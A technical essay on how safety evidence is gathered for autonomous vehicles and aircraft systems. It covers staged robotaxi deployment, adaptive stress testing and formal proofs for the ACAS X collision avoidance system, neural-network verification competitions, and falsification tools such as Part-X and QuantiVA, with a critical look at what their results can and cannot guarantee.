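The argument from aircraft software assumes that all the evidence must exist before the system enters service. A company can instead release a few cars, restrict where they drive, and expand as the record grows. Bishop and colleagues, whose work Salako and Muhammad summarise, call a formal version of this "confidence bootstrapping". At each stage, conservative Bayesian inference gives a minimum probability that the system will operate without failure for a limited period ahead. The operator extends exposure as failure-free operation raises that minimum.

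Robotaxis have expanded in roughly this way, though not necessarily under such a rule. By its own figures, Waymo drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Its total across all cities rose from about 50 million miles at the end of 2024 to 271 million in June 2026.

Expanding a fleet in stages does not by itself make the car safer or provide evidence that it is safe. Suppose a fleet has driven 1 million miles without a death and its operator wants to reach 275 million. If the assessor began with no opinion about the death rate, the chance of reaching that total without a death is about 1 in 275, whether the operator expands in two stages or in fifty. If the assessor had good reason to be 90% sure that the car's death rate is a hundredth of human drivers', the chance was at least 87% from the start. Staging therefore requires a strong prior,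 as reducing the mileage did.

Expanding a fleet in stages limits the harm from an unsafe car. A car that killed people a hundred times as often as human drivers do would probably cause a death within its first million miles, and the operator could withdraw it while the fleet was still small. A car only slightly deadlier than human drivers would probably pass the early stages, and its extra deaths would become apparent only after billions of miles, when many people were already riding in it.

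## An aircraft collision avoidance system

Waymo can judge its cars by their injury crashes, but mid-air collisions are far too rare to judge collision avoidance software by its record in flight. Engineers have to rely on simulation and mathematical proof. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to replace an older system, TCAS, has had an unusual amount of both.

### How ACAS X chooses its advice

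Large passenger and cargo aircraft in most of the world must carry a collision avoidance system. About 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, it tells the pilot how to change the aircraft's vertical speed, for example "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". It can later strengthen the advice to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse it. If both aircraft carry the system, the two systems exchange messages so that the aircraft don't both climb.

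The designers of ACAS X modelled an encounter between aircraft as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which the current state, the latest action and chance determine the next state. They then had a computer work out which advice best balances the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, rather than writing the advice by hand. The computer stored the results in a table that the system uses in flight.

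A failure here is a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce the FAA's comparison of the two systems by Monte Carlo testing:

| Simulated encounters | Failures with TCAS | Failures with ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| 75.2 million | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 6.0 million | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 5,700 |
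| 100,000 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 53 |

ACAS X does better on every set, and on another set it also halved the number of alerts. But its failure probability differs by a factor of about 100 between the last two rows, because each set represents a different mix of encounters.

### Searching for the most likely failure

The designers also needed to know how the remaining failures happen, so Lee and co-authors introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 to find the most likely failure.

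The method treats testing as a second Markov decision process, in which the adversary's actions are the disturbances and ACAS X is part of the environment. In each simulated second, the adversary picks a disturbance, the simulator moves the aircraft, and the adversary receives a reward. In the ACAS X tests, the disturbances were the pilots' own changes of speed, climb and turn. Once a pilot began to follow an advisory, the advisory determined the vertical motion, and the adversary could control only speed and turn.

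The reward has three parts:

- At every step, the adversary receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability density.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses the miss distance, which is how far apart the aircraft were at their closest.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total is the most likely one. When runs are safe, the miss distance steers the search towards closer passes.

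The ranking depends on the scale of these numbers. One failure that Lee and colleagues found had a probability density of 5.3 × 10^−18, which has a logarithm of about −40. If the miss distance is in feet, a safe run that misses by 600 feet loses 600 points and ranks far below the failure. In miles, it would lose only about 0.1, and a likely safe run could outrank the failure unless the bonus was large. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives a version for ACAS X with an infinite penalty for runs that do not fail. Every failure then ranks above every safe run, but the reward no longer shows which safe run came closest to failing.

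The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal memory, so the testers could not save a situation and return to it. Instead, they controlled the random seeds. A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same draws. The adversary picks one seed per step, and the simulator turns it into a disturbance. The search returns to an earlier moment by restarting the encounter and replaying the seeds that led there. But neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search can't make a promising manoeuvre slightly sharper.

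Monte Carlo tree search decides which seeds to try. It builds a tree in which each branch is a seed and each path is the beginning of an encounter. A single run goes as follows:

1. From the start, the search follows the branch with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward that followed this branch in earlier runs, N is the number of visits to the current point, n is the number of times the search took this branch, and c is a constant. The second term grows for branches that the search has neglected.
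2. If the point has fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 branches, the search first adds a new random seed.
3. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds the point and finishes the encounter with random seeds.
4. It updates the averages along the path and remembers the best run so far.

Each two-aircraft search had 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps. By the rule in step 2, that allows about 320 different seeds for the first second of the encounter. If the runs were spread evenly, each seed would get about six to explore what follows. The search concentrates on the more promising seeds, but it still covers only a tiny part of what could happen.

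### What the search found

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions drawn from a statistical model of American radar data, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs per search, they found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Plain Monte Carlo testing found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time.

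The 18% is not a failure probability, because the search started from positions likely to lead to trouble and then looked for the worst continuation. Several failures depended on timing. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. Others required a sudden dive or climb towards a passing aircraft. The researchers thought these were even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the warning of nearby traffic that real pilots would already have had.

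The three-aircraft tests exposed a weakness in the design. Aircraft coordinate in pairs, and an aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others go around it. In some encounters all three received conflicting messages, so all three got the same advice and kept closing on each other. The ACAS X team already knew of the problem and was working on it, as was the TCAS team.

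These searches could find only failures that the simulator could produce. Its sensors had no noise, every aircraft carried the same system, and every pilot obeyed exactly five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one. The searches therefore could not find failures caused by a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignores an advisory.

In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues searched for encounters that one system handles and the other does not. They ran two simulators side by side on the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and rewarded the adversary when ACAS X failed and TCAS stayed safe. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions and found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed. With the roles swapped, they found 39 in which only TCAS failed, which they describe as 39% more. But runs from the same start tend to resemble each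 other, so counting starting positions is fairer, and this gives 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in twenty.

In two of the three cases described in detail where only ACAS X failed, TCAS avoided the failure by alerting earlier. ACAS X reduces unnecessary alerts partly by alerting later. The experiment showed the designers that this choice can lead to failures, but it could not show how often.

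### What an empty search is worth

The search found no failure in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues write that their form of tree search converges to the best solution as the number of runs increases, but this convergence is asymptotic, so it doesn't guarantee that the search will find an existing failure within 2,000 runs. They acknowledge that finding no failure is inconclusive, and their timing experiment suggests that short searches miss failures, because the search found failures in more encounters as they allowed it more time.

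*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives an example in which the wait is long and tree search does very badly. The search makes 20 choices in a row, each between two actions. Choosing the first action all 20 times earns a reward of 1. Leaving that path at the first choice earns 0.95, leaving it at the second earns 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. The prospects therefore look worse with each step along the best path until the final one. The search settles on 0.95 and explores further only when the term for neglected branches has grown large enough.

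The delays compound because each point on the path gets far fewer visits than the point before it. Under the usual rule, for a point to get n visits, the point before it must get at least e^(n/2D²), where D is the number of choices. Coquelin and Munos also tried a rule that explores more, which lowers the requirement to n²/D⁴. They calculated that even this rule needs at least 10^156,837 runs to find the best path through 20 choices.

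That number comes from an algebra error, which adds the exponents as 1 + 2 + 3 and so on when they should double each time, as 1 + 2 + 4 and so on. Recalculating from the rule itself still gives more than 10^60 runs. Picking actions at random would find the best path after about a million runs on average, far fewer than the guided search needs in this example.

There is no evidence that aircraft encounters mislead the search this badly, and the random endings in step 3 could still lead it to a failure by chance. But one of the failures in the comparison with TCAS began with an aircraft turning away before it turned back. A guarantee has to cover misleading cases too, because the tester can't know in advance whether the system under test contains one.

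A search that finds no failure therefore gives no upper bound on the failure probability. If the 2,000 runs had been independent draws from the disturbance model, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.15% for that encounter. The rule does not apply here because the search chooses seeds based on earlier results. Finding nothing with a method that exposed 18 failures is probably better evidence of safety than finding nothing with random runs, but the convergence theorem does not quantify that evidence. A tester who wants both to find failures and to bound their probability has to make both search runs and independent random runs.

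### Proving when advice is safe

A proof can rule out failures altogether, within a model. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) models an encounter between two aircraft as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion, described by differential equations, with discrete events such as a new advisory. It identifies the positions and speeds from which a given advisory keeps the aircraft apart, and proves the result with theorem-proving software.

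A simplified calculation shows what such a condition looks like. Two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same altitude, and one receives the advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Its pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. Once the aircraft has reached the full rate, its height gain t seconds after the pilot's reaction is

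25t − 25²/(2 × 8) ≈ 25t − 39 feet.

The aircraft gains 100 feet about 5.6 seconds after it starts to climb, which is 10.6 seconds after the advice. The advice is safe if the two aircraft are still at least 500 feet apart horizontally at that moment. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, they must be about 9,000 feet apart when the system gives the advice. A pilot who takes ten seconds to react needs another 4,000 feet. If the other aircraft begins the same climb at the same time, the vertical distance between them does not increase.

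*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) returns to this proof and describes two forms of the condition. The first refers to all future moments of the flight. Its clear meaning makes the proof simpler, but a computer checks it too slowly for use in an aircraft. The second is an explicit formula that a computer can check fast enough.

Jeannin and colleagues compared their conditions with the advice that a real version of ACAS X gave, and found counterexamples, which are states where the advice failed a condition. The simplest condition requires the first advisory to be enough on its own, so a counterexample to it doesn't necessarily mean a collision. A later advisory might still separate the aircraft. Even so, a counterexample gives the designers a precise situation to examine, and it can come from a part of the table that no simulated encounter has used.

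The theorem assumes that the pilot responds within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration, that the system knows where both aircraft are, and that the other aircraft holds a steady course. Many of the failures from adaptive stress testing involve an aircraft that turns or suddenly changes its rate of climb, so they fall outside these assumptions and do not contradict the theorem. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes the steady-course assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions.

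### Proofs about a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, advises turns instead of climbs. Its table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft hardware has little memory. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

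A network can behave correctly at every point testers try and still give bad advice somewhere in between. For this reason, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, considered an earlier certification method insufficient, though it tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Their algorithm takes a property and either finds an input that violates it or shows that none exists among the infinitely many in the stated range.

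Each network has 300 units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If each unit's behavior were fixed as one or the other, the network would reduce to linear equations, which the standard simplex method can solve. But 300 units allow 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Reluplex avoids listing them all by temporarily allowing values that break the ReLU rule and correcting them one unit at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only after correcting the same unit five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled all the others. The general problem is NP-complete, so some networks of this size could still take impractically long to check.

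| Property of the ACAS Xu networks | Networks | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved | 11 hours |
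| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

Three more properties each held on one network, and checking each took between 6 and 50 hours. The 35 counterexamples in the second row were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The counterexample in the last row was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

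Katz and colleagues also measured how much the inputs could vary without changing the advice, which matters when sensors are inaccurate. At three of five test points, no change of up to 0.1 in the inputs altered the advice. At the other two, a change of 0.05 could alter it. The program rounded numbers as it calculated, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its safeguards against rounding errors do not make the results completely certain.

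These proofs cover a single decision. They don't depend on how quickly a drone turns or what the other aircraft does next, because neither appears in the properties. Sensor errors don't invalidate a proved property as long as the measured inputs stay within its range. But a network that never outputs "clear" when another aircraft is directly ahead could still recommend a turn that leads to a collision. Katz and colleagues hoped to combine their method with Jeannin and colleagues' method to prove that following the networks' advice keeps aircraft apart.

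### How far network verification reaches now

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for verification tools, and checks that took days in 2017 now take seconds. In an annual competition, the tools answer queries about whether a given property holds for a given network. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47. One of the three, PyRAT, proved the first property in the table above for all 45 networks, taking one to three seconds per network.

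Whether a tool can verify a larger network depends as much on the property being checked as on the network's size. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each concerned small changes to the pixels of one picture. It answered 38 of 60 queries about much smaller classifiers, which the organisers had chosen to cover a range of difficulty. It also proved 123 of 200 properties of two transformers, the type of network used in language models, though these had only two or three layers.

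Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose faulty tools, because the set's makers had removed most of the queries with counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one such answer, including the winner, which gave one on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they had an AI write it.

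A proof by computer is only as reliable as the program that produced it. The organisers want to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. For now, agreement between several independent tools, as on the ACAS Xu queries, is good evidence that an answer is right.

Proving that a vehicle stays safe, and not just that its network gives a certain answer, requires a model of how the vehicle moves. The 2026 competition included 12 queries of this kind, on control tasks whose state has two to six numbers. Three tools answered all 12, and half of the answers were counterexamples. An ACAS Xu encounter takes seven numbers to describe, even without a delayed response or another aircraft that changes course.

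## Benchmark controllers for engines and aircraft

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification software, has a falsification category for tools that search for failures. The tools search simulated systems, including an automatic transmission, an engine's fuel controller, a pacemaker and an F-16 fighter that must pull out of a dive before it hits the ground. Because the teams test the same models, a failure found by one tool but missed by another shows that the second tool's empty search was weak evidence of safety.

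### Searching for low robustness

A falsification tool searches for the disturbances that give the lowest robustness, which is negative when a run fails. In the transmission model, the disturbances are the throttle and brake positions. The tool represents them as a finite list of numbers, such as one throttle and one brake value for every five seconds. It simulates a run, calculates the robustness, uses the results so far to choose new values, and repeats. If the car must stay below 120 mph for 20 seconds, the robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that time, so the tool searches for the throttle and brake values that make the car go fastest.

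*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools with uniform random search. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, each with at most 1,500 simulations. The table covers random search and three of the tools. It gives the number of trials that found a failure and, in brackets, the average number of simulations those trials needed.

| Requirement | Random search | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
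|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| Transmission: engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 10 (19) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) |
| Transmission: speed below 50 for 8 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) |
| Fuel controller: mixture recovers after a sudden throttle change | 0 | – | 10 (3) | 10 (1) |
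| Five cars in a row: the last two keep returning to a safe gap | 0 | 8 (44) | 8 (523) | – |
| Pacemaker: 8 to 15 beats in 10 seconds | 6 (576) | – | 0 | 10 (5) |

CRLFal trains a reinforcement-learning agent that picks the inputs step by step. ForeSee uses tree search to choose which part of the requirement to try to violate. GLLMPro gives GPT-5, a language model, the requirement and the results so far, and prompts it for new inputs. In every trial, GLLMPro's first simulation broke the speed limit, probably because the model chose full throttle and no brake. The prompts kept the original signal names, and the benchmarks have been public for years, so the model may have relied on general knowledge about cars, memory of the benchmarks, or both.

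Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner, and guided search sometimes does worse than random search. Random search found a violation of the pacemaker requirement in six trials, while ForeSee found none. On the third requirement in the table, random search found a violation in all ten trials, while ARIsTEO, which searches an approximation of the system that takes less computation to run, found one in four.

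That requirement shows how robustness can mislead a search. A failing run must keep the engine below 3,000 rpm and still exceed a speed of 50. If a run reaches 4,500 rpm and a speed of 60, the formula takes the larger of two numbers, 1,500 for the excess engine speed and −10 for the speed margin, so the robustness is 1,500. Driving faster or slower does not change the robustness until the engine speed falls by almost all of that excess. ForeSee is designed to avoid this problem by working on one part of the formula at a time.

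### When the tools find nothing

One of the models is a steam condenser whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a run. None of the tools that tried it in 2026 found a failure. The model had not changed since 2025, when a tool called FReaK found a failure in each of ten trials, after an average of 45 simulations (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, 2025). FReaK did not enter in 2026. It fits a linear approximation to the system, calculates which states the approximation can reach, and tests the worst of them on the original system.

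Some search algorithms have convergence theorems. Simulated annealing, which the tool ATheNA uses, makes random changes to the inputs. It always accepts a change that lowers the robustness, and accepts one that raises it by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). The "temperature" T falls during the search, so increases become less likely to be accepted. Bruce Hajek proved in 1988 that the search converges to the global minimum if T after k steps is d/ln(k + 1) and d is at least the increase in robustness needed to escape the deepest local minimum that isn't global.

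This cooling is extremely slow. If the climb is 10 feet of robustness, the temperature after 1,500 steps is still about 1.4, and the search accepts a change that raises robustness by a foot almost half the time. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 10^20 steps. Practical searches therefore cool faster, and the theorem no longer applies to them.

*Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems* (Bhatia and Frazzoli, 2008) describes a search that always stops, either by finding a failure or by proving that none exists for inputs up to a chosen fraction of their full strength. The method divides the possible states of the system into small boxes. If a box is small enough and a weakened input can reach one point in it, the unused strength is enough to reach every other point, so the algorithm can mark the whole box as reachable. When it can reach no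 new boxes and none of the reachable ones is unsafe, the proof is complete and holds for runs of any length.

The number of boxes rises steeply as they get smaller. In an example with five dimensions, the finest boxes were 1.7 units wide, which limits the proof to inputs of at most 57% of full strength. Halving the width four more times would raise this to 97% but multiply the number of boxes by about a million. The method also needs the system's equations, which must be linear apart from switches between modes. Bhatia and Frazzoli note that a similar search would work for nonlinear systems if someone could derive a suitable box size for them.

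Testers can also measure how thoroughly they have covered the space of disturbances. Dispersion, a common measure, is the distance from the most isolated untested point to its nearest test. If every disturbance ranges from 0 to 1 and the tester wants a test within 0.1 of every point in each dimension, covering three disturbances takes 125 tests, and covering ten takes about 9.8 million.

A tester can't infer anything about safety from full coverage in this sense without knowing how fast robustness can change between tests. If it can change by at most 200 feet per unit of distance, a dispersion of 0.1 and a robustness above 20 feet in every test would prove that no failure exists. For a black-box system, nobody knows that limit. Dispersion also weights a gap among common disturbances the same as a gap among disturbances that never occur.

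### Predicting the runs between the tests

A Gaussian process is a surrogate model that gives a predicted robustness and a standard deviation for every untested input. It replaces the unknown limit with the statistical assumption that nearby inputs give similar results. The correlation between results usually falls with distance as e^(−θ × distance²), where θ sets how quickly it falls.

Suppose robustness averages 50 feet with a standard deviation of 40, and one test gave 10 feet. If the robustness at an untested input has correlation r with that result, its predicted value is 50 − 40r feet, with a standard deviation of 40√(1 − r²). With r = 0.99, the prediction is about 10 feet with a standard deviation of about 6, and the chance of failure is about 3%. With r = 0.8, the prediction is 18 feet with a standard deviation of 24, and the chance of failure is about 23%. A surrogate that overestimates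 how smoothly the system behaves will therefore greatly understate the uncertainty between tests.

Bayesian optimisation uses these predictions to choose the next test. A common rule, expected improvement, picks the input with the largest expected drop below the lowest robustness so far, so it favours inputs with low predicted robustness or large uncertainty. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) extends Bayesian optimisation to several simulators of different accuracy. At each step, its algorithm chooses the input and simulator that together offer the most expected information per unit of computation. The algorithm found failures with less computation than using the most accurate simulator alone.

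### Part-X

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, use Gaussian processes to address the case where a search finds nothing. They argue that the lack of finite-time guarantees keeps falsification tools out of certification. Their algorithm estimates what share of the input space fails, and where. It assumes that the same inputs always produce the same run, and that robustness is smooth within regions, though it may jump between them. It works as follows:

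1. It runs a few tests spread over the region, fits a Gaussian process to them, and adds tests chosen by expected improvement.
2. It evaluates the surrogate at thousands of points. At each one it calculates a low and a high value for the robustness, about two standard deviations either side of the prediction.
3. If even the lowest value in the region is positive, it labels the region safe. If even the highest is negative, it labels the region unsafe.
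4. It cuts each undecided region in two along a randomly chosen dimension and repeats the process in both halves.
5. It keeps testing the labelled regions, mostly where the surrogate gives failure the highest probability, and withdraws a label that new results contradict.
6. It stops when it has used all its simulations, labelled every region, or made the undecided regions too small to cut.

The cautious estimate of the failing share adds up the unsafe and undecided regions. Another estimate uses the surrogate to predict which points inside the regions fail. Pedrielli and colleagues tried both estimates on three mathematical functions with two inputs each, counting values below zero as failures. They compared the results with 150,000 random samples.

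| Function | Failing share, random samples | Surrogate's estimate | Unsafe and undecided regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 40.7% | 40.7% | 47.7% |
| Goldstein-Price | 7.6% | 7.6% | 24.2% |
| Himmelblau | 17.0% | 17.7% | 25.1% |

The surrogate's estimates are close, but the gap for Himmelblau's function is more than six times the standard error of 150,000 random samples and far larger than the variation between repeated runs of Part-X. At least one of the two methods must therefore have an error that its own margin does not include.

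### The F-16 experiment

The F-16 model has a system that takes over in a dive and is meant to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground for 15 seconds. The tester can vary the initial roll, pitch and yaw within narrow ranges. Pedrielli and colleagues ran Part-X 50 times from each of several starting altitudes, with up to 5,000 simulations per run. They compared it with 50 rounds of random sampling that used many more simulations.

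| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs that found a failure | Random rounds that found a failure | Estimated failing share, per million | Upper 95% limit, per million | Lowest clearance Part-X found (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 687 | 702 | −38.5 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 4.9 | 12 | −0.45 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 4.2 | 10 | −0.25 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 | 9.3 | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 0.06 |
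| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 11.6 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 61.7 |

Part-X is better than random sampling at finding rare failures. At 2,338.4 feet, random sampling found no failures, while Part-X found some in 4 of its 50 runs. An engineer who ran Part-X once at that altitude would most likely have found no failures, even though the system can crash.

Each extra foot of starting altitude adds almost exactly a foot of clearance, which puts the boundary between crashing and surviving at about 2,338.44 feet. The aircraft is therefore probably safe when it starts at 2,338.5 feet, but the estimated failing share there is almost the same as at 2,338.4 feet, where failures exist. Engineers cannot use the estimate to distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one this close to the boundary. Pedrielli and colleagues call a result inconclusive when its interval includes zero, and leave the engineer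 to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or continue testing.

### What rests on the surrogate

A failure that Part-X has simulated is real even if its surrogate is wrong, but the safe labels, the failing share and its upper limit all depend on the surrogate being right. The 50 runs at each altitude used up to 250,000 simulations in total. If those simulations had been random and found no failures, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 12 per million on the failing share. Part-X's limit is only slightly lower than that at 2,338.5 feet. At 2,350 feet it is about 250 times lower, and the whole improvement comes from assuming that robustness varies smoothly between tests.

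Pedrielli and colleagues also prove bounds on how much of the space Part-X labels wrongly. The proof gives each region a probability of at least 1 − δ that its error is within tolerance, where

δ = [ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1] / n.

Here n is the number of tests in the region, α is a chosen significance level, and p is a probability taken from the surrogate. The theorem multiplies the values of 1 − δ for all regions to get the guaranteed confidence. With 30 tests, α = 0.05 and the most favourable value, p = 1, δ is 0.36. Each region therefore contributes a factor of 0.64, and with ten regions the guaranteed confidence is about 1%. Hundreds of tests in every region would give a useful figure, but Part-X keeps dividing regions into smaller ones.

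The assumptions are also hard to meet. The theorems treat the surrogate's parameters as known, while the algorithm has to estimate them from its own tests. The theorems also build on a result for randomly drawn samples, but expected improvement does not choose samples at random.

The intervals in the F-16 table come from the spread between repeated runs, so they don't account for errors common to every run. For example, one ARCH-COMP requirement is that the transmission must stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after changing into it. Part-X found a failure in all ten trials, after 67 simulations on average, yet its 95% interval for the share of inputs that fail runs from zero to zero. Random search needed 74 simulations on average to find one, which implies that about 1.3% of inputs fail. A plausible explanation is that the surrogate predicted no failing volume in any trial, so there was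 no spread to report. Langford criticised the usual margin of error for the same fault.

For the fuel controller's high-power mode, Part-X found no failures and again gave an upper limit of zero. Two other tools found failures in all ten trials, and the organisers' checks confirmed them. The F-16 results conflict in the same way, since four other entries found failures every time. These results are weaker evidence because the organisers cannot yet check them and do not state the starting altitude. Khandait and colleagues report Part-X's limits but do not analyse them in depth, and no other tool supplied any limits.

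### Safe and unsafe regions for a driving system

*QuantiVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2024) also divides the space of disturbances, but checks its surrogate against random samples. It tests Interfuser, a neural-network driving system, in simulated scenarios such as a car braking ahead or a pedestrian crossing the road. Twelve parameters describe each scenario, eight of them for the weather and the sun's position. A run fails if the car comes within 0.2 metres of another road user.

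The algorithm trains a small neural network to predict the closest distance in each run. It then finds the largest prediction error, λ, over a set of random samples. With

K = (2/ε) × [ln(1/η) + 1]

samples, the error exceeds λ in at most a share ε of scenarios, with confidence 1 − η. Li and colleagues chose ε = 1% and η = 0.1%, which requires 1,582 samples. A verification program then checks whether the predicted distance minus λ stays above 0.2 metres everywhere in the region. Each region receives one of three results:

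- "PAC-model safe" means that the check succeeded.
- "PAC safe" means that the check failed but no sampled run did.
- "Unsafe" means that the algorithm found a failure.

If the check fails, the algorithm adds samples and retrains the network. If that doesn't help, it splits the region along the parameter that most affects the predictions. In one emergency braking scenario, λ was 8.21 metres over the whole space, so the network would have had to predict at least 8.41 metres everywhere to pass. With the sun in the upper half of its range, λ fell to 1.32 metres and the check succeeded. Of nine scenario variants, two were PAC-model safe throughout, three more showed no failures, and four were unsafe.

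PAC safety and PAC-model safety give the same bound on failures, although Li and colleagues describe PAC safety as much weaker. Both limit the failing share to 1% with 99.9% confidence. The exact rule for a clean record gives the same limit after 688 random runs, without any surrogate. Fitting the surrogate does show that the car's behaviour is predictable. Large values of λ also led the researchers to runs in which the car stopped in the middle of the road or braked repeatedly for no reason, though the distance requirement counts none of these as failures.

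The 99.9% applies to a single check. Six rounds of training in up to seven regions could mean 42 checks, and the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 4.2%, even if each uses fresh samples. This is still a much stronger guarantee than Part-X's, because the random samples reveal a poor surrogate by producing a large λ.

### Estimating behaviour not yet seen

Testers can also estimate how likely the next run is to show a new type of behaviour. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 runs of the transmission model from its disturbance model and groups them by gear sequence. If 40 sequences appear, six of them only once, the estimated chance that the next run shows a new sequence is 6/10,000, or 0.06%.

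This works because a run picked at random from the 10,000 would be new compared with the others only if it were one of the six that appeared once. The chance of picking one of those is 0.06%.

If no run has failed, and any failure would be a new type, this figure is also an estimated upper limit on the failure probability. For failures defined by the requirement, the rule of three already gives a limit of 0.03% at 95% confidence. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for behaviour that nobody wrote a requirement against, such as Interfuser's stops in the road. The estimate depends on how the tester defines a type, and it is 100% if the definition is so fine that every run is its own type.

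Guided search invalidates the estimate, because its runs are not independent draws from the disturbance model. Suppose that a tester makes 1,000 random runs and six types appear exactly once, so the estimate is 0.6%. A falsification tool then spends 9,000 runs on small variations of one familiar manoeuvre. The six types still appear only once, but the formula now divides by 10,000, so the estimate falls to 0.06% although the tester has learned almost nothing about other behaviour. A search that seeks out unusual behaviour can instead push the estimate too high.

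### Volume is not probability

Pedrielli and colleagues describe the failing volume in one place as the probability of falsification and in another as the probability that a failing input exists, which are different quantities. At 2,300 feet, failing inputs certainly exist, and they fill 0.07% of the space. Neither fact shows how often the aircraft would crash in service, which depends on how often real dives begin with those angles.

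A limit on the failing share of the disturbance space gives a limit on failure probability only when the tester knows how unevenly the real disturbances are spread. If the disturbance model is nowhere more than D times as dense as a uniform distribution, the failure probability is at most D times the failing share. At 2,338.5 feet, Part-X's upper limit on the failing share is 8.8 per million. If real dives cluster in a hundredth of the space, D is at least 100, and the limit on the failure probability rises to about 1 in 1,100 or higher. D can be far larger with more dimensions. In the earlier example of ten disturbances that are each in their dangerous tenth half the time, D is at least 5^10, or almost 10 million. Multiplying 8.8 per million by that number gives more than 1, so the result doesn't limit the failure probability.

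An engineer who has a disturbance model can avoid this by adding up the probability of the unsafe and undecided regions instead of their volume. The total is an upper limit on the failure probability if the surrogate's safe labels are correct. Random runs drawn from the disturbance model already reflect how likely each disturbance is, so the limits they give are often more useful, even though they look weaker.

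## Aircraft systems that rely on a camera

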